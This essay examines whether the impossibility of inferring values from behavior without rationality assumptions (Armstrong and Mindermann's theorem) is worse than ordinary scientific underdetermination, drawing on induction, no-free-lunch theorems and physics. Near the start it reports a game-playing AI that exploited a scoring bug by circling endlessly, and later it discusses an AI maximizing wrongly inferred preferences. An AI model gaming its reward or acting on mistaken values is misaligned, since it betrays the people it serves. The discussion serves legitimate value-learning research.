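# Is the gap between values and rationality worse than ordinary scientific underdetermination?

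## What does the theorem show, and what is the objection to it?

People routinely infer what others want from what they do, and economists and computer scientists have built formal methods for doing so. Every such method needs an assumption about how well people pursue what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that without such an assumption, a person's behavior is compatible with any set of values, even if an observer knows that behavior completely. They were concerned with AI systems that would have to learn human values by watching people. Critics object that all of science rests on assumptions that observation can't prove, so one more is no cause for concern. Defenders reply that more observation can close the ordinary gaps in science but not this one.

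### Why infer values from behavior

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximize reward, a number that the designers assign to what the system does. Some tasks have an obvious scoring rule. In chess, a win counts 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, as Rawat and Rust note in their survey of the field, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Cleaning a table or scrambling an egg has no equally obvious rule, and rules that designers write by hand can reward behaviour they didn't intend. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a system trained to play the video game CoastRunners. It never finished the course because it had found a bug that let it get a high score by crashing round in circles.

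Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behavior and searches for the reward function behind it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) describe the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". They meant it for modeling how people and animals learn and for supplying a reward function to train a machine.

A machine that simply copied people could at best match human performance, as the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah points out in *What is ambitious value learning?*, whereas one that knew what people care about could do better for them than they do for themselves. A reward function also carries over to situations that nobody has demonstrated, which is why economists want one too. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied too little for past sales to show what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust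 describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danes want from a car and then computed how they would behave under other taxes. Gillingham's team found that a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on gas could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. In the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of, a team fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

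All of this work needs an assumption about how what people want leads to what they do. The usual assumption is that people choose what is best for them, perhaps with random mistakes. In the "noisily rational" version, the chance that a person takes an action grows exponentially with the action's value, so the worse a mistake is, the less often people make it. But people also make systematic mistakes. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. An observer who expects only random mistakes may interpret a mistake that someone makes every day as something that person wants. The natural remedy is to infer a person's biases and values together from the same behavior, and Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether that can work.

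Researchers already knew of a milder ambiguity, which is that many reward functions make the same behavior best even if a person is perfectly rational. For example, doubling every reward changes no choice, and a reward of zero for everything makes all behavior equally good. Ng and Russell treated this ambiguity as a key issue and proposed rules of thumb for choosing among these functions. Their observer knows that the person's behavior is the best available for whatever the person values, but Armstrong and Mindermann's observer does not.

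### The theorem and its proof

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person acting in an environment that consists of states (the situations that can arise), actions, a starting state, and a rule giving the chance of each next state after each action. A *policy*, π, is a rule saying what the person does in every state. A *reward function*, R, assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state and represents what the person values. A *planner*, p, is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all of the person's rationality and biases. For example, one planner optimizes flawlessly and another always chooses the worst option. A pair (p, R) is a *decomposition* of π if p(R) = π, meaning that the planner turns that reward function into that policy.

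The theorem assumes separate, listable states and no randomness in what the person does, but these assumptions limit it little. A state can include the person's whole history, so "tired on a Monday, after two cups already" may count as a state of its own.

Theorem 1 has two parts. First, for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. Second, for every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

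The first half takes one step to prove. Given π and R, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function, including R. This works for any R, whether it represents the person's real values, their exact opposite or a table of random numbers. The second half just states what it means for a planner to be able to produce a policy. Knowing the policy therefore rules out no reward function, and rules out only those planners that could never have produced that policy. Similarly, if we know only that two numbers multiply to 12, the first could be any number except zero, given the right second number.

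Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial. They present the result as one of the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that a learner that assumes nothing about a problem has no reason to expect success at it. A reviewer for the NeurIPS conference saw little novelty in this part because Everitt and colleagues had proved a close analog in 2017 for a learner that sees a corrupted version of its reward. The reviewer advised Armstrong and Mindermann to emphasize their further claim that a preference for simple explanations does not help. The debate is about what follows from Theorem 1, and nobody in it disputes the mathematics.

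### A coffee drinker and four explanations

A person's policy is to drink coffee when tired and decline it when rested. The table gives four pairs of values and rationality that produce this policy. Pairs (a), (b) and (c) use constructions from Armstrong and Mindermann.

| Pair | Reward when tired | Reward when rested | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | drink 1, decline 0 | drink 0, decline 1 | Greedy: returns the action with the highest immediate reward |
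| (b) | drink −1, decline 0 | drink 0, decline −1 | Anti-greedy: returns the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| (c) | drink 0, decline 0 | drink 0, decline 0 | Indifferent: returns the observed policy for any reward function |
| (d) | drink 0, decline 1 | drink 0, decline 1 | Returns the best action when rested and the worst when tired |

In pair (a), the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. When the person is tired, drinking scores 1 and declining scores 0, so the greedy planner returns "drink". When the person is rested, the scores are reversed and the planner returns "decline", so on this account the person never makes a mistake.

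Pair (b) reverses the sign of every reward and also reverses the planner. When the person is tired, drinking scores −1 and declining scores 0. The anti-greedy planner returns the action with the lower score, which is again "drink". When the person is rested, declining scores −1 and the planner returns "decline". The two reversals cancel, so the behavior is the same, but pair (b) describes a person who always does what they dislike.

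In pair (c), the person's behavior is pure reflex, because the planner returns "drink when tired, decline when rested" whatever the rewards are. The person also wants nothing, because the rewards are all zero.

In pair (d), declining is worth 1 and drinking 0 in both states. The planner returns the best action (declining) when the person is rested and the worst (drinking) when they are tired. So the person prefers not to drink coffee but chooses wrongly when tired. Suppose careful human judges would accept this as a fair account of what the person wants and where they err. Then (d) is the *intended decomposition*. Pairs (a), (b) and (c) are *degenerate decompositions*, which fit trivially because each writes the observed policy into the reward function or the planner.

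Another rival account is less artificial. Suppose drinking is worth 1 and declining 0 in both states, and the planner returns the best action when the person is tired and the worst when rested. The behavior is the same, but now the person likes coffee in both states and chooses wrongly only when rested. This could be plausible for someone who denies themselves small pleasures whenever they have the energy to. The accounts disagree about whether the person is better off with the coffee, so an assistant that acted on the wrong one could make them worse off every morning.

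A count shows how little the behavior reveals about the reward function. If the only possible rewards are 0 and 1, two states with two actions each give 2⁴ = 16 reward functions. There are four possible policies, and a planner assigns one of them to each reward function, so there are 4¹⁶ planners, about 4.3 billion. For each reward function, a quarter of the planners return the coffee drinker's policy. An observer who initially considers all planners equally probable, whatever the reward function, therefore gives the behavior a probability of one in four under every reward function, and learns nothing from it about which one is the person's.

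A different starting point would give a different answer, and that is where assumptions come in. The probability of a policy given a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p),

a sum over all planners in which each counts in proportion to how probable it was at the outset. As Armstrong and Mindermann observe, the left-hand side is undefined until someone supplies P(p), the starting probabilities of the planners.

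### What the observer already knows

Anyone who watches a real coffee drinker sees a few mornings and has to guess the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann deliberately set that difficulty aside by granting their observer perfect knowledge of the policy and the environment. The observer can already predict every action the person will take and would learn nothing from watching further. A realistic policy also covers what the person would do on a night shift, or with only decaf in the house, whether or not those situations ever arise. Every decomposition of that policy agrees on all of this behavior, because a pair counts as a decomposition only if it yields the whole policy.

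In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an informal essay on the same result, Armstrong describes an agent whose complete program fits in two sentences. The agent presses the first of two buttons over and over. Each time an outsider presses a separate switch, the agent changes to the other button. Perhaps the agent wants to press the first button and the switch overrides its wishes, as coercive brain surgery might. Perhaps it wanted to press the second button all along, and the switch frees it from a constraint. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys pressing, and the agent is rational throughout. All three accounts fit every press the agent will ever make.

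Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is without a further premise. Here, behavior is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought". They call the further premise a *normative assumption*: an assumption about values or rationality that nobody can deduce from observation and that selects among decompositions. A modest example, "People do not always do the opposite of what they want", is enough to rule out pair (b). Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions of this kind, because they judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree.

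### Simplicity as a further guide

When several theories fit the data, scientists tend to prefer the simplest, a habit known as Occam's razor. Making this preference exact requires a measure of simplicity, and the most general one is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) compares two strings of a thousand digits. A one-line loop can print a thousand 9s in a row, but no program for printing a thousand random digits is much shorter than one that writes them all out, so the random string is far more complex.

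The measure depends on the programming language, since a language can be designed to give any chosen object a very short program. For any two languages, though, an object's complexities differ by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. Rathmanner and Hutter regard languages that make this amount enormous as contrived, but admit that nobody has a rigorous definition of a natural one.

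A *simplicity prior* uses the measure to give hypotheses with shorter descriptions higher starting probabilities. In the usual form, each additional bit of program length halves a hypothesis's initial weight. Such a prior could in principle distinguish between decompositions that no behavior can tell apart, by favoring the pair with the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it would still not single out the intended pair, though their argument is partly informal, unlike the proof of Theorem 1.

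### The objection and the reply

The objection accepts the theorem but denies that the problem it identifies is special. No one can deduce from past sunrises that the sun will rise tomorrow without an assumption, such as that the future will resemble the past or that the world is simple. How to justify such an assumption is the old *problem of induction*. Science has no agreed solution and gets on well without one. People find the assumption reasonable and would happily build it into a machine. According to the objection, they can treat an assumption that connects behavior with values the same way, and plausible candidates are not hard to find. A commenter on Armstrong's essay gave the example of picking up a knife in the kitchen and using it to make a sandwich rather than to stab oneself. The commenter thought that single choice was reason enough to reject the reward functions that favor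 the stabbing.

The reply is that rival theories about the sun make different predictions. If one theory predicts that the sun won't rise next Tuesday, we can test it by waiting until Tuesday. Pairs (a) to (d) make the same predictions about every cup of coffee the person will ever drink or decline. With unlimited data and reasoning power, a scientist could finish the work of prediction, but someone asking what the coffee drinker values would still have all four pairs to choose from. The sandwich is evidence against a wish to be stabbed only if we already assume that people tend to do what they want. No observation favors the intended pair over its rivals, so more data cannot close the gap.

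## Is this the problem of induction again?

### What every learner has to assume

Bread has always nourished people, and everyone expects it to keep doing so. In 1739 David Hume asked what justifies this expectation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, he considered two kinds of argument, "demonstrative" and "probable", and concluded that neither could justify it. A demonstrative argument fails because bread could stop nourishing people without any contradiction. A probable argument relies on past patterns having continued, but that is a reason to expect them to continue only if the future resembles the past, which is what the argument was meant to show.

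The *no-free-lunch theorems* are a mathematical version of a similar worry. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known ones in 1997, about searching for the best solution to a problem, and Wolpert proved others about learning from examples. These others score a learner only on cases it hasn't seen. All learners get the same average score across every rule that could govern those cases.

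Suppose a learner has seen two green emeralds and must predict whether each of the next two will be green or blue. A learner that always predicts more of the same gets two right if both are green, none if both are blue, and one in each of the two mixed cases, so it averages one correct prediction across the four possible outcomes. A learner that always predicts a change also averages one, as does every other learner.

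*The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (Wolpert, 2021) argues that it doesn't help to answer that some rules are more likely than others to hold in the real world, unless someone can say which ones. Loosely speaking, there are "as many priors" (sets of starting probabilities) under which one learner beats another as under which it loses.

Even a predictor with unlimited memory and computation needs an assumption. *Subjectivity in Inductive Inference* (Gilboa and Samuelson, 2011) studies such a predictor when it ranks theories only by how well they fit the data. However much data it has, some of the theories that fit perfectly predict that the next observation will be 0 and others predict 1, so it ends up guessing. It does much better if it also starts with its own ranking of theories, chosen before it sees any data, and uses the highest-ranked theory that the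 data haven't refuted. If the true theory is in the ranking, the predictor eventually reaches it and makes no more mistakes.

Many philosophers accept this. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) describes a "Bayesian establishment view" on which evidence justifies a conclusion only relative to starting probabilities, and nothing justifies those absolutely. Science proceeds anyway, and the objection to Armstrong and Mindermann is that we should treat values the same way. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) takes roughly this approach. It accepts that many values fit any given behavior, and proposes adding prior information about the person's values and beliefs to get a probability for each candidate set of values. If some assumption is unavoidable everywhere, the useful question is how much one has to assume, which a short post called *other versions of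 no free lunch in value learning* identifies as the key question.

Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as a no-free-lunch theorem, which invites comparison with the problem of induction. They also apply a theorem of this family, by Everitt and colleagues, to an assistant that must act for a person whose reward function could be anything. A policy's *regret* is how much less reward it earns than the best possible policy for that reward function. Whatever the assistant does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the maximum possible. Suppose the assistant can bring coffee or not, and the person's reward is 1 for one of these and −1 for the other. Bringing coffee to someone who hates it gives a regret of 2. An assistant that flips a coin has an expected regret of 1 whether or not the person likes coffee, and no strategy guarantees a lower expected regret.

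### Which gaps could an observation close?

Philosophers of science say that evidence *underdetermines* a theory when it does not rule out the theory's rivals, which can happen for different reasons. In *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, Norton (2003) distinguishes several of these reasons from the much stronger thesis that every theory has rivals that all possible evidence would support equally well, and he rejects that thesis. A simple way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether some possible observation would favor one rival over another.

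Often the observer just hasn't seen enough. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, someone spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but it is consistent with one orange and eight apples, two and six, three and four, or four and two. Looking in the shopping bag would show which combination the shopper bought.

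Fitting a curve to data raises a similar difficulty. Gilboa and Samuelson ask what comes after 1, 2, 4, 8. The obvious rule doubles each number and predicts 16. But the formula

g(n) = −(1/3)n⁴ + (7/2)n³ − (73/6)n² + 18n − 8

also gives exactly 1, 2, 4 and 8 for n = 1 to 4, and its next value is 7. Infinitely many other formulas fit too. Still, the fifth number will refute at least one of these two rules.

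The philosopher Nelson Goodman built a trickier case with the invented word "grue." An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The two hypotheses make different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. A skeptic can then propose a new word with a later date, and so on forever, which is why no amount of data solves the problem of induction. But each rival hypothesis can be tested once its date arrives. Norton regards this broad reading of grue, on which any pattern can continue in any number of ways, as a version of Hume's problem.

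He separates Hume's problem itself from underdetermination. Hume's skeptic denies that past evidence supports any conclusion about the future, so for the skeptic the question of whether it supports one theory over another never arises. *Physics and science* (2020), by contrast, proposes that the two problems are connected, because even if a theory has beaten every rival so far, the next rival might be better, just as the next loaf might fail to nourish. This is a fair point about rivals that scientists haven't tested or thought of yet, but those rivals could do better or worse when tested.

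Another problem, raised by the French physicist Pierre Duhem, looks closer to the coffee drinker's case. A scientific hypothesis predicts nothing without background assumptions, so a failed prediction doesn't show whether the hypothesis or an assumption is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Newton's mechanics, which predicted the wrong orbit for Uranus. Astronomers kept the mechanics and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Astronomers later tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit with another planet, Vulcan, but failed. Claims about values have the same structure, since "she doesn't want coffee" predicts nothing until someone adds how well she pursues what she wants. But astronomers could point a telescope at the place where the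 extra planet should have been. If behavior is the only evidence, an observer can look for the planner only in the behavior it was brought in to explain.

That leaves empirically equivalent theories, which agree on every possible observation, past and future. One of Norton's examples is the physicist Hendrik Lorentz's view that one state of motion was true rest, even though no observation could show which. Physicists can't choose between such theories by measuring more, though they have other ways of handling them. The decompositions of a single policy are also equivalent as far as behavior goes. Norton accepts that equivalent pairs turn up now and then in science, but calls the claim that they always exist "little more than speculation". For values and behavior, however, Theorem 1 proves that they always exist, with a rival decomposition for every other reward function.

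### How the odds move, or don't

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, makes the contrast exact. For two rival hypotheses H₁ and H₂ it reads

odds after the data = odds before × P(data | H₁) / P(data | H₂).

The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*. It compares how strongly each hypothesis led one to expect what happened.

Suppose someone comparing the two rules for 1, 2, 4, 8 favors doubling by 9 to 1. To allow for misprints, each rule gives a 90 percent chance to the number it predicts and a 1 percent chance to the number its rival predicts. If the fifth number is 16, the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.01 = 90 and the odds rise to 810 to 1. If it's 7, the ratio is 1/90 and the odds fall to 1 to 10, so the observer now favors the other rule after seeing just one more number. For the sixth number, doubling predicts 32 and the formula gives −14, so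 the odds can move by another factor of 90.

On the intended account of the coffee drinker, the person prefers not to drink coffee but chooses wrongly when tired. On the fully rational account, the person always does what they want. Suppose an observer favors the intended account by 9 to 1. Both accounts predict with certainty that the drinker will have a cup on a tired morning, so when this happens, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1. The same is true of rested mornings, so the odds are still 9 to 1 after a thousand mornings. Adding randomness to the drinker's behavior doesn't change this as long as both accounts imply the same chance of each action, because the likelihood ratio is still 1.

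The data can still raise the probability of both accounts at the expense of others that predicted different behavior, but they never shift probability from one of the two to the other.

The difference is clearest when people start out disagreeing. Suppose one person favors doubling by 9 to 1 and another favors the formula by 9 to 1. If the next numbers are 16 and 32, the first person's odds on doubling rise to 72,900 to 1 and the second person's to 900 to 1, so both are now practically certain of doubling. Two people who disagree in the same way about the coffee drinker will still disagree by exactly as much after observing everything the drinker does in a lifetime.

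Gilboa and Samuelson similarly found that many rankings of theories lead to successful prediction, as long as each ranking distinguishes finely enough between theories. A poor ranking delays success because the predictor has to work through more wrong theories, but refutations eventually correct it. If the ranking is of decompositions that all yield the same policy, however, no refutation can correct it, and whichever decomposition starts at the top stays there.

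Scientists also guard against their own preferences by testing theories on new experiments. According to Wolpert, a central assumption of scientific method is that the theory that best predicts results its inventors hadn't seen will probably also do best on later results. The no-free-lunch theorems show that nothing justifies this assumption without further assumptions, but it does let scientists rank theories. They can't use it to rank the accounts of the coffee drinker, because those accounts predict each new morning equally well.

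*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay replying to the comparison with science, describes a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. The relative probability of the two theories never changes, but this does no harm because a physicist could use either to make the same predictions. The essay argues that preferences are different because an AI that maximized the wrong ones could act very differently from one that maximized the right ones. A commenter gave the example of heroin. People who try it behave as if they want it, so a machine could infer that everyone wants it and that not trying it is a mistake.

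### Do no-free-lunch theorems apply to science?

In 2021 the philosopher Ravit Dotan used a no-free-lunch theorem to argue that accuracy alone can't decide between scientific theories. She reasoned that if we assume nothing about the world, every hypothesis has the same expected error, so scientists must also rely on values unrelated to truth, such as social goals. If she is right, science also has a gap that evidence can't fill, which makes the comparison with value learning look stronger.

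Critics reply that giving every possible rule equal weight is itself an assumption, and one that can't be applied consistently. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen illustrates this with a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimeters. If all side lengths are equally probable, the chance that the next cube has a side of at most 1 centimeter is one half. But a cube that size has faces of at most 1 square centimeter, out of a possible 4, so if all areas are equally probable, the chance is one quarter. Its volume is at most 1 cubic centimeter, out of a possible 8, so if all volumes are equally probable, the chance is one eighth. Choosing between these answers requires an assumption about which quantity to treat as equally probable across its range.

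Wolpert denies that his theorems rest on any belief in equal weights. He calls them a tool for comparing learners, and points to a version that averages over all possible priors instead of all possible rules. Critics answer that this version still assumes equal weights, but over priors instead of rules. Rathmanner and Hutter doubt that anyone who has seen only black ravens really thinks the next one is as likely to be white, or half black and half white, as black.

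The critics have the stronger argument about science, because no scientist has a reason to start from equal weights. Their criticism also applies to the count in the coffee example, which treated all 4.3 billion planners as equally probable. It doesn't apply to Theorem 1, which states which pairs exist and doesn't average over them. It also doesn't change the fixed odds between two decompositions of one policy, because their likelihood ratio is 1 under any prior. The no-free-lunch theorems are therefore a weak basis for linking the two problems. A scientist can escape them by starting from sensible probabilities and correcting the details with data, whereas an observer of values can start from sensible probabilities but can't use data to correct the errors in them.

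### Why a simplicity prior is enough for prediction

A simplicity prior is one way to choose starting probabilities, and in theory it works very well for prediction. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, proposed a method now called *Solomonoff induction*. The predictor gives a starting weight to every hypothesis that a computer program could express, typically 2⁻ᵏ for a program k bits long, and forecasts by taking the weighted average of the hypotheses' forecasts. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the weights, so hypotheses that forecast badly lose influence.

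Sterkenburg gives a bound on how much this predictor can lose. The measure is *log loss*: a forecaster who gave probability q to what then happened loses −log₂ q bits. That is 0 bits for certainty, 1 bit for a probability of one half and 2 bits for one quarter. For any hypothesis with starting weight w, and any sequence of observations however long,

predictor's total loss − hypothesis's total loss ≤ −log₂ w.

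The predictor's probability for the whole sequence is a weighted sum over all hypotheses, so it is at least w times the sequence's probability under this one hypothesis. Taking logarithms proves the bound. If w = 2⁻ᵏ, the extra loss is at most k bits.

Suppose the coffee drinker's policy takes 100 bits to write as a program. Then the predictor loses at most 100 bits in total over any number of mornings. Each time it gives the drinker's actual choice a probability of one half or less, it loses at least 1 bit, so this can happen no more than 100 times. The predictor needs no information about coffee or people beforehand.

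This isn't a complete answer to Hume. It assumes that a computer program could describe the pattern. Also, no computer can run the ideal predictor, as Sterkenburg explains with an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any predictor that a computer can run, one can write a program that calculates its forecast at each step and then outputs a symbol to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. The program's output follows a definite rule, but the predictor never learns it. The weights also depend on the programming language. Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains the method's success, since the bound holds for any weights that leave no hypothesis at zero. Rathmanner and Hutter are more enthusiastic, and take Solomonoff's method to show that general learning is possible if the world has some structure.

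Both sides of that argument are talking about prediction, which for the coffee drinker means learning the policy. Some programs in the mixture might produce the policy by modeling a person who dislikes coffee and slips when tired, and others by modeling a person who never slips. These programs make identical forecasts, so the predictor's error bound would be the same even if all the weight were on the wrong one. If one program is 3 bits shorter than another, it starts with 8 times the weight, and that ratio never changes. Whether the shortest program contains the intended account depends on program lengths, and the predictor's success is not evidence either way.

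### When the observer sees only some of the behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows the whole policy, which no real observer does, so the objection has a good rejoinder. People who watch someone for a few mornings have to guess the rest, and they often do so by considering what the person wants. Thinking about goals is useful because it lets them predict a lot of behavior from a little information. In practice, then, a claim about someone's values makes risky predictions, and new behavior can count for or against it.

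We can calculate how much of this is right. An observer has seen the coffee drinker only on tired mornings, and the drinker had coffee every time. The observer considers four accounts, with made-up starting probabilities, and then sees the drinker decline coffee on a rested morning.

| What the drinker wants | When the drinker errs | Prediction for a rested morning | Probability before | Probability after |
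|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Never | Drink | 60% | 0% |
| No coffee | Always | Drink | 5% | 0% |
| No coffee | When tired | Decline | 25% | 71% |
| Coffee | When rested | Decline | 10% | 29% |

Before the rested morning, the observer thought there was a 70 percent chance (60 plus 10) that the drinker wanted coffee. After the drinker declined one cup, the observer lowered that to 29 percent, and to that extent the rejoinder is correct.

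But a second observer could start with the same numbers and reverse both of the first two columns. "Coffee" trades places with "no coffee", "never" with "always", and "when tired" with "when rested". The two reversals cancel, as in pair (b), so each row predicts the same behavior as before. This observer begins with a probability of 30 percent that the drinker wants coffee, sees the same declined cup and ends with 71 percent. The two observers agree about what the drinker will do next but draw opposite conclusions about what the drinker wants. That can't happen with the number sequence, where a 16 favors doubling over the formula for every observer. The first observer's numbers reflect a normative assumption that people usually want what they always choose, and this assumption determines whether the declined cup is evidence for or against wanting coffee.

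The general formula separates the two tasks. For a pair (p, R) that produces policy π,

P(p, R | data) = P(π | data) × P(p, R | π).

The first factor is the probability of the policy given what the observer has seen. Learning it is ordinary induction, with all of Hume's difficulties. The second is the probability of this particular pair given the policy. It doesn't depend on the data, because behavior is evidence about a pair only through the policy the pair produces. The last two accounts in the table share a policy. Their odds were 25 to 10 before the rested morning and 71 to 29 after it, the same ratio apart from rounding, and no later morning will change it.

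The gap between values and rationality is therefore only partly the same as the problem of induction. Both problems require an assumption that observation can't justify, and anyone who rejects every such assumption will learn neither what people do nor what they want. A real observer also has to solve the problem of induction to find out the policy. But even a complete solution would give the observer only the policy, which Theorem 1 already takes as given.

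## What does science do with rival theories that no observation can separate?

An observer who knows a person's whole policy still has to choose between rival accounts that agree about everything the person does. Physicists have faced similar choices without much harm to physics. Philosophers of science have suggested four ways to handle such rivals. If values pose no special problem, at least one of the four should also work for the coffee drinker.

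### Cases from physics and geometry

Isaac Newton believed in absolute space, a fixed background against which every object is either moving or at rest. But steady motion through it would have no detectable effect, just as passengers below deck on a smooth voyage can't tell that their ship is moving. Acuña's *Artificial Examples of Empirical Equivalence* describes how Bas van Fraassen used this fact to construct a family of rival theories. Each consists of Newton's laws plus a claim about how fast the solar system's center of gravity is moving through absolute space. Newton chose zero, but any other constant velocity, such as 100 kilometers per second, gives exactly the same predictions.

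Lorentz's theory of light and electricity also includes a state of rest, that of the ether, the medium he thought light traveled through. In his theory, an object moving through the ether shrinks in its direction of motion and a moving clock slows down, both by the factor √(1 − v²/c²), where v is the speed through the ether and c is the speed of light. At 60 percent of the speed of light this factor is 0.8, so a meter stick is 80 centimeters long and a clock loses 12 minutes every hour. People traveling with the stick can't detect the change, because everything they could measure it with has changed as well. In Einstein's special relativity, the same formula describes how any two observers in steady relative motion measure each other's sticks and clocks, and neither observer is truly at rest. Bradley notes in *The Non-Equivalence of Einstein and Lorentz* that Lorentz endorsed a version matching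 all of Einstein's predictions only after Einstein published his theory in 1905.

The third case comes from the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who imagined flat creatures living on a disk that is hot in the middle and cools to absolute zero at the edge. Everything on the disk shrinks as it cools, including the creatures and their rulers. If the disk has a radius of 1, a short ruler at distance r from the center is 1 − r² times as long as it is at the center. On a circle halfway to the edge, it has lost a quarter of its length. It shrinks less along the radius, which runs closer to the center, so when the creatures divide the circle's circumference by its radius, they get about 7.6 instead of 2π (about 6.3). They conclude that they live on an infinite plane with a non-Euclidean geometry. One of them proposes instead that the disk is flat and finite and that all rulers shrink. Light on the disk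 bends to match the rulers, so no measurement can show which theory is right.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach extended this to real space. As Acuña explains, Reichenbach showed that measurements fit any geometry in a very broad class if we add a "universal force" that distorts all measuring instruments alike and that nothing can block.

### One theory in two wordings

Sometimes apparent rivals are the same theory in different words. A textbook that uses meters doesn't compete with one that uses feet, and switching the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout modern science wouldn't produce a new theory. Norton, who takes the second example from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, suspects that many famous cases of empirical equivalence are also one theory in different words.

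Norton argues that a proof that two theories are observationally equivalent has to cover every observation either theory predicts, and usually the only manageable way to describe them all is through each theory's own central concepts. A short proof therefore has to match the concepts of one theory with those of the other. If they match completely, the two are probably one theory. If one theory has something left over, the other makes the same predictions without it, so the leftover part probably represents nothing real. Norton allows that someone could still insist that the theories differ. He claims only that when a proof of equivalence is short, we can't rule out that the theories are variants of each other.

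Absolute velocity fits this argument well, because physicists have learned to write Newton's mechanics without it. The difficulty was to keep absolute acceleration, which has visible effects, such as water climbing the sides of a spinning bucket. Acuña explains how to define acceleration without absolute velocity. An object is at rest relative to one steadily moving viewpoint at the start of a period, and relative to another at the end. The second viewpoint's velocity relative to the first, divided by the length of the period, is the object's average acceleration. The calculation doesn't require knowing how fast either viewpoint is moving through space itself.

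Lorentz's ether fits less well. Norton treats its state of rest as the leftover part, but Bradley replies that Lorentz's theory needs it. Lorentz kept Newton's conception of space and time. Under that conception, the basic laws of electricity and magnetism can hold for only one state of motion, and the ether determines which one. If we delete the ether's state of rest and change nothing else, observers in relative motion can no longer all use those laws. To get special relativity, we must also replace Newton's time with one in which such observers disagree about which events are simultaneous. Norton's conversion includes a step of this kind, but that step changes far more than the wording.

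Frost-Arnold and Magnus (2010), in *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination*, take a middle position. They compare standard particle physics with a theory that adds an undetectable dragon in the garage. If scientists invent a dragon detector a century from now, the two theories will turn out to have been different all along, so the dragon can't safely be dismissed as a figure of speech. Frost-Arnold and Magnus find no rule for deciding when rivals are really one theory, but suggest asking whether future scientists might be able to tell them apart and whether the disputed part helps scientists develop the theory.

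Theorem 1 has a one-line proof, so Norton's reasoning suggests that decompositions of the same policy may also be variants of one theory. Some are, such as when a person is fully rational and doubling every reward is like switching from meters to half-meters. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this harmless because the person's preferences stay in the same order, and an assistant that maximized the doubled rewards would behave as before.

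Pairs (a) and (b) also convert into each other without loss if we reverse the signs of both the reward function and the planner. As descriptions of behavior, they could well be one theory in two wordings. But suppose we tell an assistant to maximize the person's reward. When we switch pairs, we must convert that instruction too, just as builders who switch from meters to feet must convert their plans. The converted instruction would be to *minimize* the person's reward. If we leave the instruction unchanged, the assistant will do opposite things depending on which pair we gave it.

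We could go further and discard the reward function, since "drink when tired, decline when rested" predicts every cup without mentioning what the person wants. This leads to the view that no decomposition is the true one, and leaves the assistant with nothing to maximize. Frost-Arnold and Magnus's second question gives a reason to resist, because thinking about what people want helps us predict what they will do. But this is only a reason to keep some reward function, and it doesn't favor any of the pairs because they all have one.

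### Support from other theories

The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin deny that theories with the same predictions always have the same support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argued in 1991 that two theories' predictions may match only temporarily, because scientists improve their instruments and the background assumptions they use to derive predictions. They also argued that a theory can gain support from evidence it doesn't itself predict. For example, continental drift implies both that regions once had very different climates and that magnetism points in different directions in old and young rocks. Finding this difference in magnetism supports the claim about climate, even though that claim alone implies nothing about magnetism.

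Evidence of this sort may favor Einstein over Lorentz. The two theories agree in all their predictions only if every law of nature, including those governing the matter in a meter stick, has the same mathematical symmetry as the laws of light. Bradley points out that this shared symmetry is a coincidence in Lorentz's theory, whereas Einstein built it into space and time. Acuña (2013) argues in *On the Empirical Equivalence Between Special Relativity and Lorentz's Ether Theory* that evidence can decide between the theories even though their predictions are identical. Acuña and Dieks also use this case to test Laudan and Leplin's proposal and find that its core works. They conclude that empirical equivalence is an ordinary scientific problem.

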